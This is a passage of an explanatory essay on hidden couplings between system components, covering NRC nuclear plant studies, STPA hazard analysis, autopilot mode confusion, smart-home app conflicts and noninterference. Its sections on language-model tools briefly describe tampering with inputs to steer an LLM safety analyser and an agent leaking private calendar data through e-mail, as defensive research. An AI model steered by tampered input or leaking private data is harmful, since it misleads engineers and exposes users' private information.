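Several utilities had meanwhile searched their own plants. In 1978, Commonwealth Edison reviewed more than 9,000 event reports to see whether similar events could happen at its Zion plant in Illinois. It recommended about five investigations or modifications. The events it highlighted did not match the Oak Ridge list well, even though both teams had used the same kind of report. Differences in definition explain part of the mismatch. The NRC counted only unanticipated dependencies, so the result also depended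 on who reviewed the reports. The staff noted that after the loss of a power supply, one engineer might expect the same consequences that surprised another.

At Diablo Canyon in California, Pacific Gas and Electric looked for equipment that could damage safety systems by moving or breaking in an earthquake. It identified many possible interactions. Inspections and calculations showed that some were harmless, and the utility modified the plant to deal with others. But it made some of these changes only because that was cheaper than proving them unnecessary, and it reported them together with the essential ones, so nobody could tell how much the programme had improved safety.

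The most extensive utility study covered 23 systems at Indian Point 3, north of New York City, and filled 25 volumes. It found several potential problems, but the owner had to report only one to the NRC. A pipe that might break in an earthquake was connected, without adequate isolation, to a system designed to survive one. The remedy was to keep a manual valve shut.

However, the utility had assumed from the start that its redundant safety systems shared no dependency that would let one malfunction disable them all. It mainly searched for ways ordinary equipment could affect safety equipment, so the search did not cover hidden couplings between two safety trains.

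Each of these programmes cost its utility millions of dollars, according to Jordan. The NRC staff believed the programmes had improved safety, but the utilities did not think the improvement was significant.

### Two laboratories at one plant

In mid-1983, the NRC arranged a more controlled comparison at Indian Point 3. Two national laboratories, Brookhaven and Lawrence Livermore, searched the same parts of the plant using essentially the same documents, and each could spend up to $1 million. Both concentrated on functional couplings.

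Brookhaven combined fault trees with failure modes analysis. Livermore used a dependency graph, a diagram or matrix that records which components can affect which others. The analyst enters only the direct links, for example that a pump needs a motor and the motor needs a power supply. A computer then derives the indirect ones, such as the pump's need for the power supply. The graph can represent loops, as when a generator needs cooling water from a pump that the generator powers. But if the analyst leaves out a direct link, the computer cannot derive indirect links from it.

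Both laboratories identified a very large number of possible failure combinations, few of which mattered much for safety. But Brookhaven found one serious defect. *Fault Tree Application to the Study of Systems Interactions at Indian Point*, by Youngblood, Hanan and colleagues, reports that a single failure could have disabled low-pressure injection, which cools the reactor after a large or medium-sized leak. If one particular station battery had been unavailable when the emergency signal came, both pumps that recirculate the water would have been lost, along with other vital equipment. The plant's owner confirmed the finding, immediately changed its procedures, and modified the switching logic for one of the safety power supplies.

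The defect violated the plant's design rules, but neither a major risk assessment nor the utility's own search had found it. The assumption behind that search could explain why the utility missed it, though the published accounts do not confirm this.

Livermore highlighted different problems, one involving cooling-water pumps and valves that operators had set up wrongly before a loss of outside power, and the other a broken linkage inside a circuit breaker. The staff concluded that success depended less on the method than on the analyst's skill and the level of detail in the model. That fits the results, but a single trial of each method at one plant is weak evidence that the methods are equally good. The trial also left out human error, the containment systems and the functions that shut down the reactor, so neither laboratory searched the whole plant.

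The NRC staff emphasised that the search had cost $2 million and found few significant interactions. But it also found a previously unnoticed fault that could disable emergency cooling. Whether the search was worth the money depends on how many similar faults remained at other plants, and the programme provided no way to estimate that number.

### Why the NRC stopped short of requiring broad searches

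NRC's *Item A-17* reported in 1989 that the staff did not recommend further broad searches, because earlier ones had not proved cost-effective and could not guarantee that they had found every adverse interaction. In its letter to the plants, the NRC said more bluntly that even a full search would not give much assurance of finding most of these interactions, and that they would probably continue to happen.

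The lack of a guarantee is a weak reason by itself, since no inspection finds everything. The cost argument is stronger, although the staff could compare the cost only with the value of what the searches had found. They accepted that a properly focused search for certain types of coupling, followed by repairs, should improve safety.

The NRC therefore added no requirements under A-17 and directed attention to particular problems through other programmes:

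- Plants were already examining their individual weaknesses, and the NRC asked them to consider flooding and leaking water in that work. In 1988 its staff had proposed that each plant certify a flooding analysis separately, but the final letter required no response.
- Inspectors would walk through older plants to check that the equipment needed to shut down the reactor, and to keep it safe for 72 hours, could survive an earthquake.
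- A separate programme would deal with electric power. At some plants, no rule prevented indefinite operation with a closed breaker between two supplies that were supposed to be independent.
- Plants and the NRC would continue to study events and warn others. Staff reviewed new reports every day and briefed managers every week.

Water received special attention because it can damage equipment beyond repair, whereas operators often have time to restore lost cooling or compressed air.

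Learning from events costs less than a broad search, but the first plant with a problem may get no warning. The approach also works best when plants are similar. The NRC described each adverse interaction as unique to its plant, though it saw common characteristics in a number of them. Engineers elsewhere might have checked their batteries in general after reading a report from Zion, but they could not have learned from it that one battery at Indian Point 3 supported both pumps.

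### What still worried the advisory committee

The advisory committee had wanted every utility to carry out a systems interaction study without waiting for detailed guidance. It also objected to assumptions that analysts used to keep their studies manageable. Analysts usually treated an earthquake, a fire and a pipe break as separate events, although an earthquake can cause the other two. If a component was not needed in an accident, they assumed it would simply stop, when it might instead start up and do harm. They also treated equipment as either fully working or fully failed.

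The staff had not dealt with these concerns under A-17. In 1986, the NRC started another programme to define them well enough to judge their importance. According to the NRC's summary, the programme produced 21 potential issues. The staff assigned 11 to the examinations of individual plants and stopped treating the other 10 as separate issues, mostly because existing programmes covered them. One of the 10 was the failure of digital control systems.

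Partial failures remained contentious. For ventilation, the staff argued that losing part of the cooling would be less harmful than losing all of it, so an earlier study of total loss covered both. This is plausible for room temperature, but a partial failure is not always less harmful than a total one, as the earlier case of air pressure and control rods shows.

An NRC office had recommended that every plant test what happens when compressed air pressure drops gradually. The agency adopted the office's other four recommendations, which led plants to find and fix dozens of problems. It did not adopt this one because the staff thought the test would be expensive and might itself disturb plant safety. The committee replied that someone still needed to show that a gradual loss of air was not a safety problem at any plant.

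### Why control systems did get new requirements

A parallel programme, A-47, examined control systems that keep a plant running normally but have no formal safety role. NRC's *Item A-47* describes a narrower question than A-17's. The staff looked for control failures, alone or in selected combinations, that could lead to excessive pressure, too much or too little cooling, overfilling, or an unwanted change in the nuclear reaction.

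This programme did produce new requirements in 1989. Plants needed protection against overfilling the reactor vessel or the steam generators, and against letting the steam generators run dry. They had to check this protection periodically and change some emergency procedures for small leaks. Most plants already had substantial protection, so the improvements applied to those that needed more.

The difference probably lies in how the staff framed the two problems. They began A-47 with a short list of harmful outcomes, and a device that stops the water at a maximum level works whatever caused the level to rise, so nobody has to find the coupling first. In A-17, they began with the couplings, which have no common remedy and cannot be listed to a natural end. But protection like the water-level device covers only outcomes that someone has thought to list. In the factory, a high-level cutoff on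 tank B would not have kept out the rinse water, because the level never rose above normal.

### How risk assessments treat dependencies today

A probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees with event trees, which trace how an accident develops as each safety system works or fails. By 1989, the NRC required such an assessment for every future plant. Analysts now give each piece of equipment known to be shared, such as the battery in the earlier example, a single name wherever it appears in the trees. They also model dependence between human actions, because an operator who has misunderstood the situation is more likely to get the next step wrong too. They walk through the plant to assess the risks from flooding, fire and earthquakes.

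Analysts also add common-cause failures for groups of similar components. In the United States, they often use alpha factors, which extend the β-factor method by giving separate probabilities for the failure of exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the NRC.

These additions improve the estimate, but they usually cover identical components within one system. A hidden coupling between two systems may be missing from both the fault trees and the common-cause figures. The staff's evaluation in Jordan warned that analysts underestimate risk when they treat dependencies inadequately. A low figure may therefore come from a well-separated plant or from an incomplete model. Because analysts build fault trees from failures, they could easily leave out an automated action like the one in the factory.

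## Analysing control actions and the beliefs behind them

Unlike fault tree analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for harmful actions as well as failures. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed it from the view that accidents come from inadequate control, and that component failures are only one of the things a system has to control. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a set of constraints on a system's behaviour, such as a limit on the pressure in a reactor. Losses occur when interactions between parts violate a constraint, even if no part has broken.

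The basic unit of the analysis is a control loop. A controller, which can be a person or a program, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses the actions using a process model, its picture of the system's current state. This may be just a few variables in a program, while psychologists call a person's process model a mental model. The process model of the factory's controller contained only the level in tank B.

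### The four steps

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out the steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. Choose the losses to prevent, such as an injury or a spoiled batch, and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses.
2. Model the control structure. Draw each controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
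4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

For the third step, lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires.
- It gives an unsafe command.
- It gives a potentially safe command too early or too late.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

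Few commands are unsafe in every state, so the analyst also has to record when each one would do harm.

Like the NRC's A-47 programme on control systems, STPA begins with a short list of bad outcomes, but the analyst then looks for their causes.

### Kletz's batch reactor

In 1982, the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described an accident at a computer-controlled reactor in England, which Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) retell in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*. The computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser that removed heat from the reactor. If the computer detected a fault in the plant, its specification required it to leave both controls where they were and sound an alarm.

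One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling. It sounded the alarm and held the cooling water at its low rate. Although no component had failed, the reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the reactor's contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The designers probably wanted the system to hold everything still after a fault because that gives people time to find out what is wrong. This works if the process is steady, but a reactor that has just received catalyst is about to produce much more heat, so its controls have to keep changing to keep it safe.

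An analyst could have applied the four steps to this design before the accident. In step 1, the loss is a release of chemicals, and the hazard is that the reaction produces more heat than the condenser removes. In step 2, the diagram shows the computer, its two valves, the operators who hear the alarm, and the warning signals from the rest of the plant. The gearbox appears only as the source of one of those signals, far from the cooling water. Step 3 produces a table like this:

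| Way of being unsafe | Adding catalyst | Increasing the cooling water |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No reaction, so no hazard | The reactor overheats if catalyst is present |
| Given | The reactor overheats if cooling is unavailable | Some wasted water, but no overheating |
| Too early or too late | Too early, heat builds up before the cooling is ready | Too late, heat builds up in the meantime |
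| Stops too soon or goes on too long | Too long, the reactor receives too much catalyst | Too soon, the cooling stays too low for the heat produced |

The lower-right cell describes the accident. At this stage, the analyst knows that an interrupted increase in cooling would be dangerous but has no reason to think about gearboxes.

Step 4 exposes the coupling because the analyst has to explain what could interrupt the increase in cooling water. Leveson and Stephanopoulos list control flaws that can serve as prompts. The valve might stick, a sensor might give a false reading, or the control logic might fail to enforce the constraint. To check the control logic, the analyst has to search the specification for any rule that can stop the cooling water from increasing, and would find the rule about faults. That rule connects the condenser to the gearbox and to every other part of the plant that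 can send a fault signal.

The same rule creates a hazard at the catalyst valve. If a fault signal arrived while that valve was open, the computer would hold it open, and catalyst would keep flowing unless something else stopped it.

One remedy is to let the increase in cooling continue during an alarm. Another is to keep the catalyst valve shut until the cooling water has reached its full rate, so that any later hold leaves the reactor cooled. The second also protects the reactor if the computer crashes, and nobody has to list every rule that might interrupt the increase.

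A fault tree could represent this accident. An analyst would write "computer holds cooling water at a low rate" under "too little cooling", and the algebra would work as usual. But the analyst has to think of that event first, and people listing failures tend to look for ways the computer might violate its specification. Leveson and Stephanopoulos complain of fault trees with boxes labelled only "Software Fails", which would not have helped here. STPA's advantage is that it prompts the analyst to look at correct behaviour too. It is harder to judge how often the prompt works from an accident whose cause is already known.

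The list of control flaws also includes a process that changes without a matching change in its control logic, as happened at the factory.

### When the process model is wrong

A process model can be wrong from the start or become wrong because feedback is missing, false or late. The light at Three Mile Island was a sneak indication that gave the operators a false model of the relief valve.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in coastal Washington state that installed anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Moving with the engine off is a reasonable sign of theft on land, but every car parked on a moving ferry does it. Neither the device's designers nor the ferry operator had a drawing that showed both the car's motion sensor and the ferry crossing. The devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the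 cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks removed them.

In 2014, workers at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming its reactors with ethylbenzene. Operators and designers believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had originally supported this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The two reacted and produced gas. Meanwhile, too much liquid collected in a separation vessel, and an automatic protection system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose until a reactor exploded. Leveson notes that the safety features had worked as designed until the vessels burst.

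The plant's hazard analysts shared the false belief. STPA would have led them to ask when closing the outlet was unsafe, and they might have seen that doing so would trap any gas. But if they were sure that no reaction was possible, they could easily have dismissed the danger. STPA can direct analysts' attention to an assumption like this one, but they would still need to have the catalyst tested to check it.

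### Mode confusion in the cockpit

People who supervise automation need a model of both the automation and the process it controls. This is difficult when the same command has different effects in different modes, which can lead to mode confusion. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, shows how to search for mode confusion with a computer.

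His example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed altitude capture, the function that makes the autopilot level the aircraft off at the chosen altitude. A separate setting, the pitch mode, controls how the aircraft climbs. It can hold a chosen rate of climb or airspeed, and until the aircraft is close to the chosen altitude, the pilot can switch between the two without changing where the aircraft will level off.

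Near the chosen altitude, however, the autopilot disarms altitude capture and changes to a third pitch mode, which flies the curve that levels the aircraft off. In the simulator, the captain selected a new airspeed, and three seconds later the autopilot made this change. A tenth of a second later, he turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and because capture was no longer armed, nothing remained to stop the climb. The main clue on the display was a small window that went blank. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet while climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain noticed and intervened, and it levelled off at about 5,500 feet, which in real traffic could have been another aircraft's altitude.

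Here the captain was the one who unknowingly undid a protection, although the autopilot had made this possible by changing modes on its own.

### Checking the automation against a belief

Model checking mechanically searches R(s), the set of every state that a simplified system can reach, and tests whether a stated property always holds. Rushby wrote two descriptions and ran them side by side. The first represents the autopilot with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture is armed. The second represents the pilot with one variable, whether the pilot believes the climb has a limit. In this simple mental model, arming capture sets a limit, which stays until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it.

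The two descriptions agree if this condition holds:

pilot believes there is a limit = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is levelling off)

A program called Murφ then tried the possible events in different orders, looking for a state that broke the condition. It took a quarter of a second to find this sequence:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Real limit | Believed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
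| Start | Rate of climb | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Rate of climb | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a rate of climb | Rate of climb | No | No | Yes |

In the third row, the autopilot has disarmed capture, but the pilot's belief is still correct because the aircraft is levelling off. The belief becomes wrong only in the last row, where the pilot takes an action that would have been safe a few seconds earlier.

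Rushby already knew about this surprise when he built the model, so finding it was not a blind test. Checking the repairs was a better test. Leveson and Palmer had examined the same problem by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft was holding its altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new divergence. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold the current altitude partway through the climb, the repaired design would disarm capture, but the pilot would still believe it was armed. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might upset other behaviour, but they had not reported this case.

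After Rushby corrected it, the program found that pressing the capture button a second time could leave the pilot believing the limit was cancelled while the aircraft went on levelling off. He chose to make the autopilot ignore the button during that phase. The search then covered all seven reachable states without finding an error.

He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reversed the pilot's belief at random. The design was still free of surprises if a light showed whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. A designer can use such a model to compare a new light with a change in the logic before building either.

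Seven states are very few, but model checkers routinely handle tens of millions in other fields. A larger problem is that the results apply only to what is in the two descriptions. Rushby did not know whether his model of the autopilot matched the real one, and nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly. He argues that a plausible model is enough, because the aim is to find designs likely to cause mistakes, and training manuals can suggest what pilots are likely to believe. The method does not cover a pilot who is overloaded or recalls the wrong model. Simulator trials with test pilots would come closer to real behaviour, but they can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences, so the two approaches work best together.

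Byrnes and Sturton (2019) later applied the idea to vehicles in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, which examined a specification for a system with a human driver. They found 23 transitions where the specification allowed more than one behaviour, so two manufacturers could follow it and build systems that behaved differently. In 52 transitions, the system did not communicate its internal state to the driver properly. These are faults in the specification, and the counts do not show how many would confuse a real driver.

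### Comparisons with older methods

According to Leveson and Thomas, many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and other established methods. In all of them, they say, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. They add that it took much less time and money. In some cases, an accident had happened that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause.

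This remarkably clean record comes from the people who developed and teach the method, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details. It is easy to believe that STPA finds more scenarios involving correct behaviour, because the older methods were not designed to look for them, but the claim that it never misses anything is much harder to accept without the full results.

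Leveson is more cautious in her later article, which compares STPA with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In HAZOP, the usual method in the chemical industry, a team goes through a design and considers deviations such as "no flow". She writes that very few scientific comparisons of the two methods exist, and that in many of them the HAZOP team was expert while the STPA team was new to its method.

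She thinks the best comparison is one by Jamal and colleagues (2022) at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant's carbon dioxide removal system went into operation, a qualified HAZOP team had analysed it and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not shut off a supply of seal gas when another unit, the methanator, tripped. The HAZOP team had not identified the need for this shutoff. An experienced STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before startup. With less than half as many people and less than half the time, it anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections the plant eventually made.

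Both methods found ordinary physical problems such as blocked valves. STPA also found the kinds of hidden coupling that matter most here: missing logic in the automation, conflicting commands from different controllers, and shared causes that defeated redundancy.

However, the comparison favoured STPA because the researchers used a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed something. HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on that incident. A fairer test would choose plants without regard to what either method had found, and would also count what STPA missed. Leveson gives the number of HAZOP's recommendations but not STPA's, so it is unclear how many false alarms came with the correct warning. John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, also appears to have co-written the study. The result is good evidence that STPA can find a serious problem that a competent HAZOP team overlooked,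 but weak evidence about how often it does.

### Objections and replies

STPA depends heavily on the analyst's skill. The analyst draws the control structure, and a controller missing from the drawing will be missing from every later step. Dependency graphs have the same weakness when a link is left out. The analyst also has to invent the scenarios in step 4. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal procedure for that step. It gives scenarios a fixed structure, helps beginners who get stuck, and lets reviewers look for gaps. This should make results more consistent, but it cannot reveal a controller that nobody drew. Leveson's complaint about inexperienced teams also implies that the method works much less well without skilled analysts.

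Another objection is that STPA produces no probabilities. Its developers regard this as a strength, arguing that probabilities suit parts that wear out or break at random, whereas a program does the same thing every time under the same conditions. Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. The handbook's example is a lithium-ion aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The malfunction also cut power to the system meant to remove the smoke.

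This shows that a calculation can be badly wrong, especially if it omits a shared cause. But an owner with 200 scenarios and money for 20 repairs still has to choose which to address. The NRC could not have compared manual and automatic switching of the emergency pumps without estimates, even uncertain ones, of how often each would go wrong. One sensible compromise is to use STPA to find the scenarios and then enter them in a fault tree, assigning probabilities only to events that have a meaningful failure rate.

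Leveson agrees that the process industry needs more independent trials of STPA, and points to the method's wide use in aviation, defence and car making. Wide use suggests that engineers find STPA helpful, but it does not show what they missed, because a coupling that the analysis overlooked stays hidden until something goes wrong.

### Language models as safety analysts

STPA takes a lot of time, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built free software for this, described in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They tested it on real STPA models made by engineers and researchers, and report that language models completed the tasks with high accuracy. This supports using language models for routine parts of the work. Testing whether they can find couplings that human analysts missed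 would be harder, because the existing STPA models would not contain those couplings to check against.

A tool of this kind can itself cause hazards if engineers rely on a faulty analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The controllers in its diagram include the language model, the checks on its output, the gate that releases a finished report, and an engineer on call. Checking each control action for the four ways it could be unsafe revealed hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, or a report e-mailed with validation errors remaining. Someone could also tamper with the description of the system under study to steer the analysis. The paper derives 29 principles from these hazards and ties each to a particular point in the tool's code. This goes further than a proposal on paper, but linking a principle to code does not establish that the resulting analyses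 are safer.

### STPA for an agent's tools

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI agent's use of tools. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail. Suppose a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the colleagues why. Each tool has worked, but the agent has passed private information from the calendar to the colleagues.

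The researchers adapt the first steps of STPA. They list everyone with a stake in the calendar and what each person values, then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The other participants value prompt notice, so a delay is a loss. From the behaviours that could cause these losses they derive requirements, and then turn the requirements into rules about tool calls that a program can check:

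| Type of rule | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|
| Forbidden | Private data must not flow into an e-mail to someone without access to it |
| Required | After each change to an event, one e-mail must go to every participant |
| Allowed without asking | The first notice to each participant after a change |
| Needs confirmation | Including private information in an e-mail |

A separate program would check each tool call before it takes effect, so safety would not depend on the agent following the rules. The program needs labels showing which data are private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose making these labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In an open market, someone would also have to verify the labels.

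The rules have been tested only in a formal model, using a program called Alloy that examines every sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model lacked the rules, and found none after they were added. With the rules in place, the agent could still create an event, move it and notify the participants. Enforcing the rules on a working agent is future work.

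The guarantee therefore covers only the tools, labels and flows in the model. Doshi and colleagues recommend narrow agents because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. Even with three tools, the rules apply only to the calls the agent makes. If the calendar service automatically sends a notice whenever an event changes, that notice would not pass through the check on the agent's e-mail tool.

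## Finding interactions between software components

The agent's rules would not cover the calendar service's automatic notice because nobody had recorded that changing an event sends one. Software engineers have several ways to look for such unrecorded effects. They can analyze the program's code or a description of the system, or they can run the system and disturb it.

### Indirect effects in a matrix

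*Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) describes two home-automation apps that are useful separately but dangerous together. One opens a water valve to feed the fire sprinklers when it detects smoke and enough heat. The other shuts off the water when a moisture sensor detects a leak. Water from the sprinklers sets off the sensor, so the second app cuts off the sprinklers during the fire.

A dependency graph can reveal this problem before a fire does. Suppose a simplified home follows three rules: smoke starts the sprinkler, flowing water triggers a leak signal, and a leak signal shuts the water main. The analyst enters a 1 wherever the item in the row directly affects the item in the column:

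| | Smoke | Sprinkler | Leak signal | Water main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sprinkler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leak signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Water main | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 1s in the top three rows represent the rules. The 1 in the bottom row represents the plumbing, since the sprinkler gets its water from the main.

The transitive closure of this matrix adds the indirect effects. If item i affects k, and k affects j, then i affects j through k, so the computer enters a 1 in row i and column j. It repeats this until nothing changes:

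| | Smoke | Sprinkler | Leak signal | Water main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sprinkler | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leak signal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Water main | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sprinkler's row now has a 1 in the sprinkler's own column, so the sprinkler affects itself. To find out how, the analyst follows the loop and gives each step a plus if the two items change in the same direction and a minus if they change in opposite directions. Starting the sprinkler turns on the leak signal (plus). The leak signal stops the flow from the main (minus). Less flow from the main means less water from the sprinkler (plus). Multiplying the signs gives a minus, so starting the sprinkler causes it to shut off.

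The result depends on the entry for the plumbing, which is in neither app's code. Without that entry, the closure would still show that smoke shuts the water main, but not that the sprinkler affects itself.

The closure also includes loops that do no harm. A sprinkler reduces the smoke that started it, and an analyst who recorded this effect would find a second loop, also with a minus sign. The sign therefore doesn't distinguish this loop, which is the sprinkler's purpose, from the first, which defeats the sprinkler.

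A 1 also doesn't record the conditions under which one component affects another, so a valve that opens only when a tank is below 40% looks the same as an open pipe. An effect also doesn't always pass through an intermediate component. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* points out that information may be allowed to flow from a first component to a second and from the second to a third, while the second deliberately keeps the first's information from reaching the third. These false paths multiply in large systems. If each of 1,000 components directly affects three others chosen at random, the closure will show that a change in one can reach about 940 of them, which is little help in deciding where to look.

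### Features that conflict

Telephone engineers ran into this problem when they added optional services to their networks. They call it feature interaction, which *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014) defines as one feature influencing another's behaviour in producing the system's overall behaviour.

Suppose a parent blocks calls from the home telephone to an expensive number, and their child's friend forwards all incoming calls to that same number. When the child rings the friend, the call reaches the blocked number. The screening feature checked only the number the child dialled, which was allowed, and the forwarding feature redirected the call as the friend had set it to do.

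*Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (2014) calls two features conflicting if engineers can add either one to a system but cannot build a system that satisfies both. The two telephone features conflict in this sense if screening must prevent the telephone from ever connecting to the blocked number. They are compatible if screening only has to check the dialled number, though the parent may get an unexpected bill. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) observes that engineers can usually blame such problems on weak specifications that did not anticipate the interaction.

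Even a small program can have many interactions. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) uses an e-mail system with 10 features and 27 interactions between them. In one interaction, a program that decrypts a message and then forwards it could send the secret text in readable form.

Telephone companies can keep a catalogue of rules that put features in a fixed order or forbid certain combinations. For example, a do-not-disturb feature may block a call before it reaches the call log, so the log never records it. A rule that runs the log first would solve this. But somebody has to discover the conflict before they can add a rule for it.

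### Model checkers for the home

Celik and colleagues built Soteria to find conflicts between apps for Samsung's SmartThings home-automation system. Soteria extracts from each app's code a model of the states its devices can be in and the events that change them. It then merges the models of apps that share a home, and a model checker tests whether the merged model always satisfies properties such as "the door is locked when nobody is home".

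The number of states can quickly become unmanageable. A thermostat with 45 settings and a power meter with 100 levels together have 4,500 combinations. Soteria therefore keeps only the values that matter to the code. If an app only ever sets the thermostat to 68°F, the model needs two thermostat states, one for 68°F and one for all other temperatures.

The researchers tested 65 apps against 35 properties. Nine apps violated at least one property on their own, and all nine came from the user community rather than from the 35 apps that Samsung had reviewed. They then examined 28 groups of apps and found violations in three groups, which contained 17 apps. These groups included some of the reviewed apps, so vetting each app separately had not been enough. In one group, some apps changed the home's mode when a switch went off or movement stopped, and others responded to the new mode by turning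 off devices, including the security system and the smoke detector.

A violated property is not always harmful. Celik and colleagues asked about the flagged apps on a SmartThings forum and got eight answers from enthusiasts. One app sounded an alarm when a flood sensor detected no water. This looked like a mistake, but a user said he relied on it to remind him to water his trees at Christmas.

*IoTSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) tested 150 SmartThings apps in 76 configurations against 45 properties. Its tool first builds a dependency graph to decide which apps to check together. It found 147 violations, 135 from interactions between apps and 12 from failed devices or lost messages. One violation required four apps. To save memory, the tool stores only a short code for each state it has visited. Two states can have the same code, so the tool may skip some states and miss violations.

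Couplings also depend on how people set up their apps. Nguyen and colleagues asked seven students to configure an app that controls either a heater or an air conditioner. Five connected it to both, so in a warm room it would have turned on both. An analysis of the app's code alone would not show this. People set up the 76 configurations by hand for the study, so the number of violations does not measure how common such problems are in real homes.

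A model checker can catch some physical couplings without any information about them. If the model lets the leak sensor report water at any time, the search will include a report during a fire and find that the water shuts off, even if the model omits the fact that sprinklers wet the sensor. However, the search will also flag coincidences that cannot happen, and it will miss effects on anything outside the model, such as water dripping into a fuse box.

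Outside services cause both false warnings and missed faults. Some apps fetch the name of a function from a server and then run that function. Soteria cannot tell which name the server will send, so it assumes that the app might run any of its functions. In a set of deliberately flawed apps, this assumption led to a false warning about an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues treat SmartThings' cloud service as trustworthy, so their tool does not look for faults there.

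### Why testing every combination fails

A home with 50 rules has 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs of rules. The numbers grow rapidly for larger combinations:

| Rules tested together | Combinations | Time at one minute per test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 20 hours |
| 3 | 19,600 | 14 days |
| 4 | 230,300 | 160 days |

The violation that needed four apps shows that the last row matters. These figures are too low, because four rules can act in 24 orders, and the result may also depend on the initial state of the house.

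Engineers can find interactions with less work by looking for pairs of components that share something, such as a variable. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019) does this for optional features in a program. Under its definition, two features interact if, for example, one sets a variable that the other uses. An interaction among three features then breaks down into pairs, so a computer only has to compare pairs.

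In another example from Celik and colleagues, three apps together lock the front door during a fire. The first turns on a light when it detects smoke, the second switches the home from "away" to "home" mode when the light comes on, and the third locks the door when the mode changes. Tests of every pair would miss this because no two of the apps cause it. Tracing what the apps share would reveal it, because the first two share the light and the last two share the mode, and a computer can join these links into a chain by computing the closure.

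The method finds only what features share in the code. The sprinkler app and the leak detector could be written by different companies and share no variables, but they would still be connected through water.

### Noninterference as a strict test of isolation

Security researchers define isolation more strictly. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes noninterference as the condition that nothing one part of a system does can affect what another part later observes.

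Let u and v be two parts of a system, and let α be any sequence of actions in the whole system. Write α∖u for the same sequence without u's actions, and out_v(α) for what v observes after α. Then u does not interfere with v if:

out_v(α) = out_v(α∖u) for every sequence α

In the factory, let u be a worker who can pour dye into tank A and v a laboratory that samples tank B. Suppose the worker pours in dye while the valve is shut, and the script's pumping then causes the valve to open. The laboratory finds dye, which it would not find if we removed the worker's action from the sequence. The worker therefore interferes with the laboratory, although the tanks were isolated when he poured. Because the definition covers every sequence, it requires isolation in every state in R(s).

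One sequence of actions is enough to disprove noninterference, but nobody can test every sequence to prove it. Researchers instead use an unwinding proof, which considers one action at a time. They show that u's actions never change anything v can detect, and that if two states look the same to v, they still look the same after the same action is taken in both. Therefore, no sequence, however long, can reveal to v what u did.

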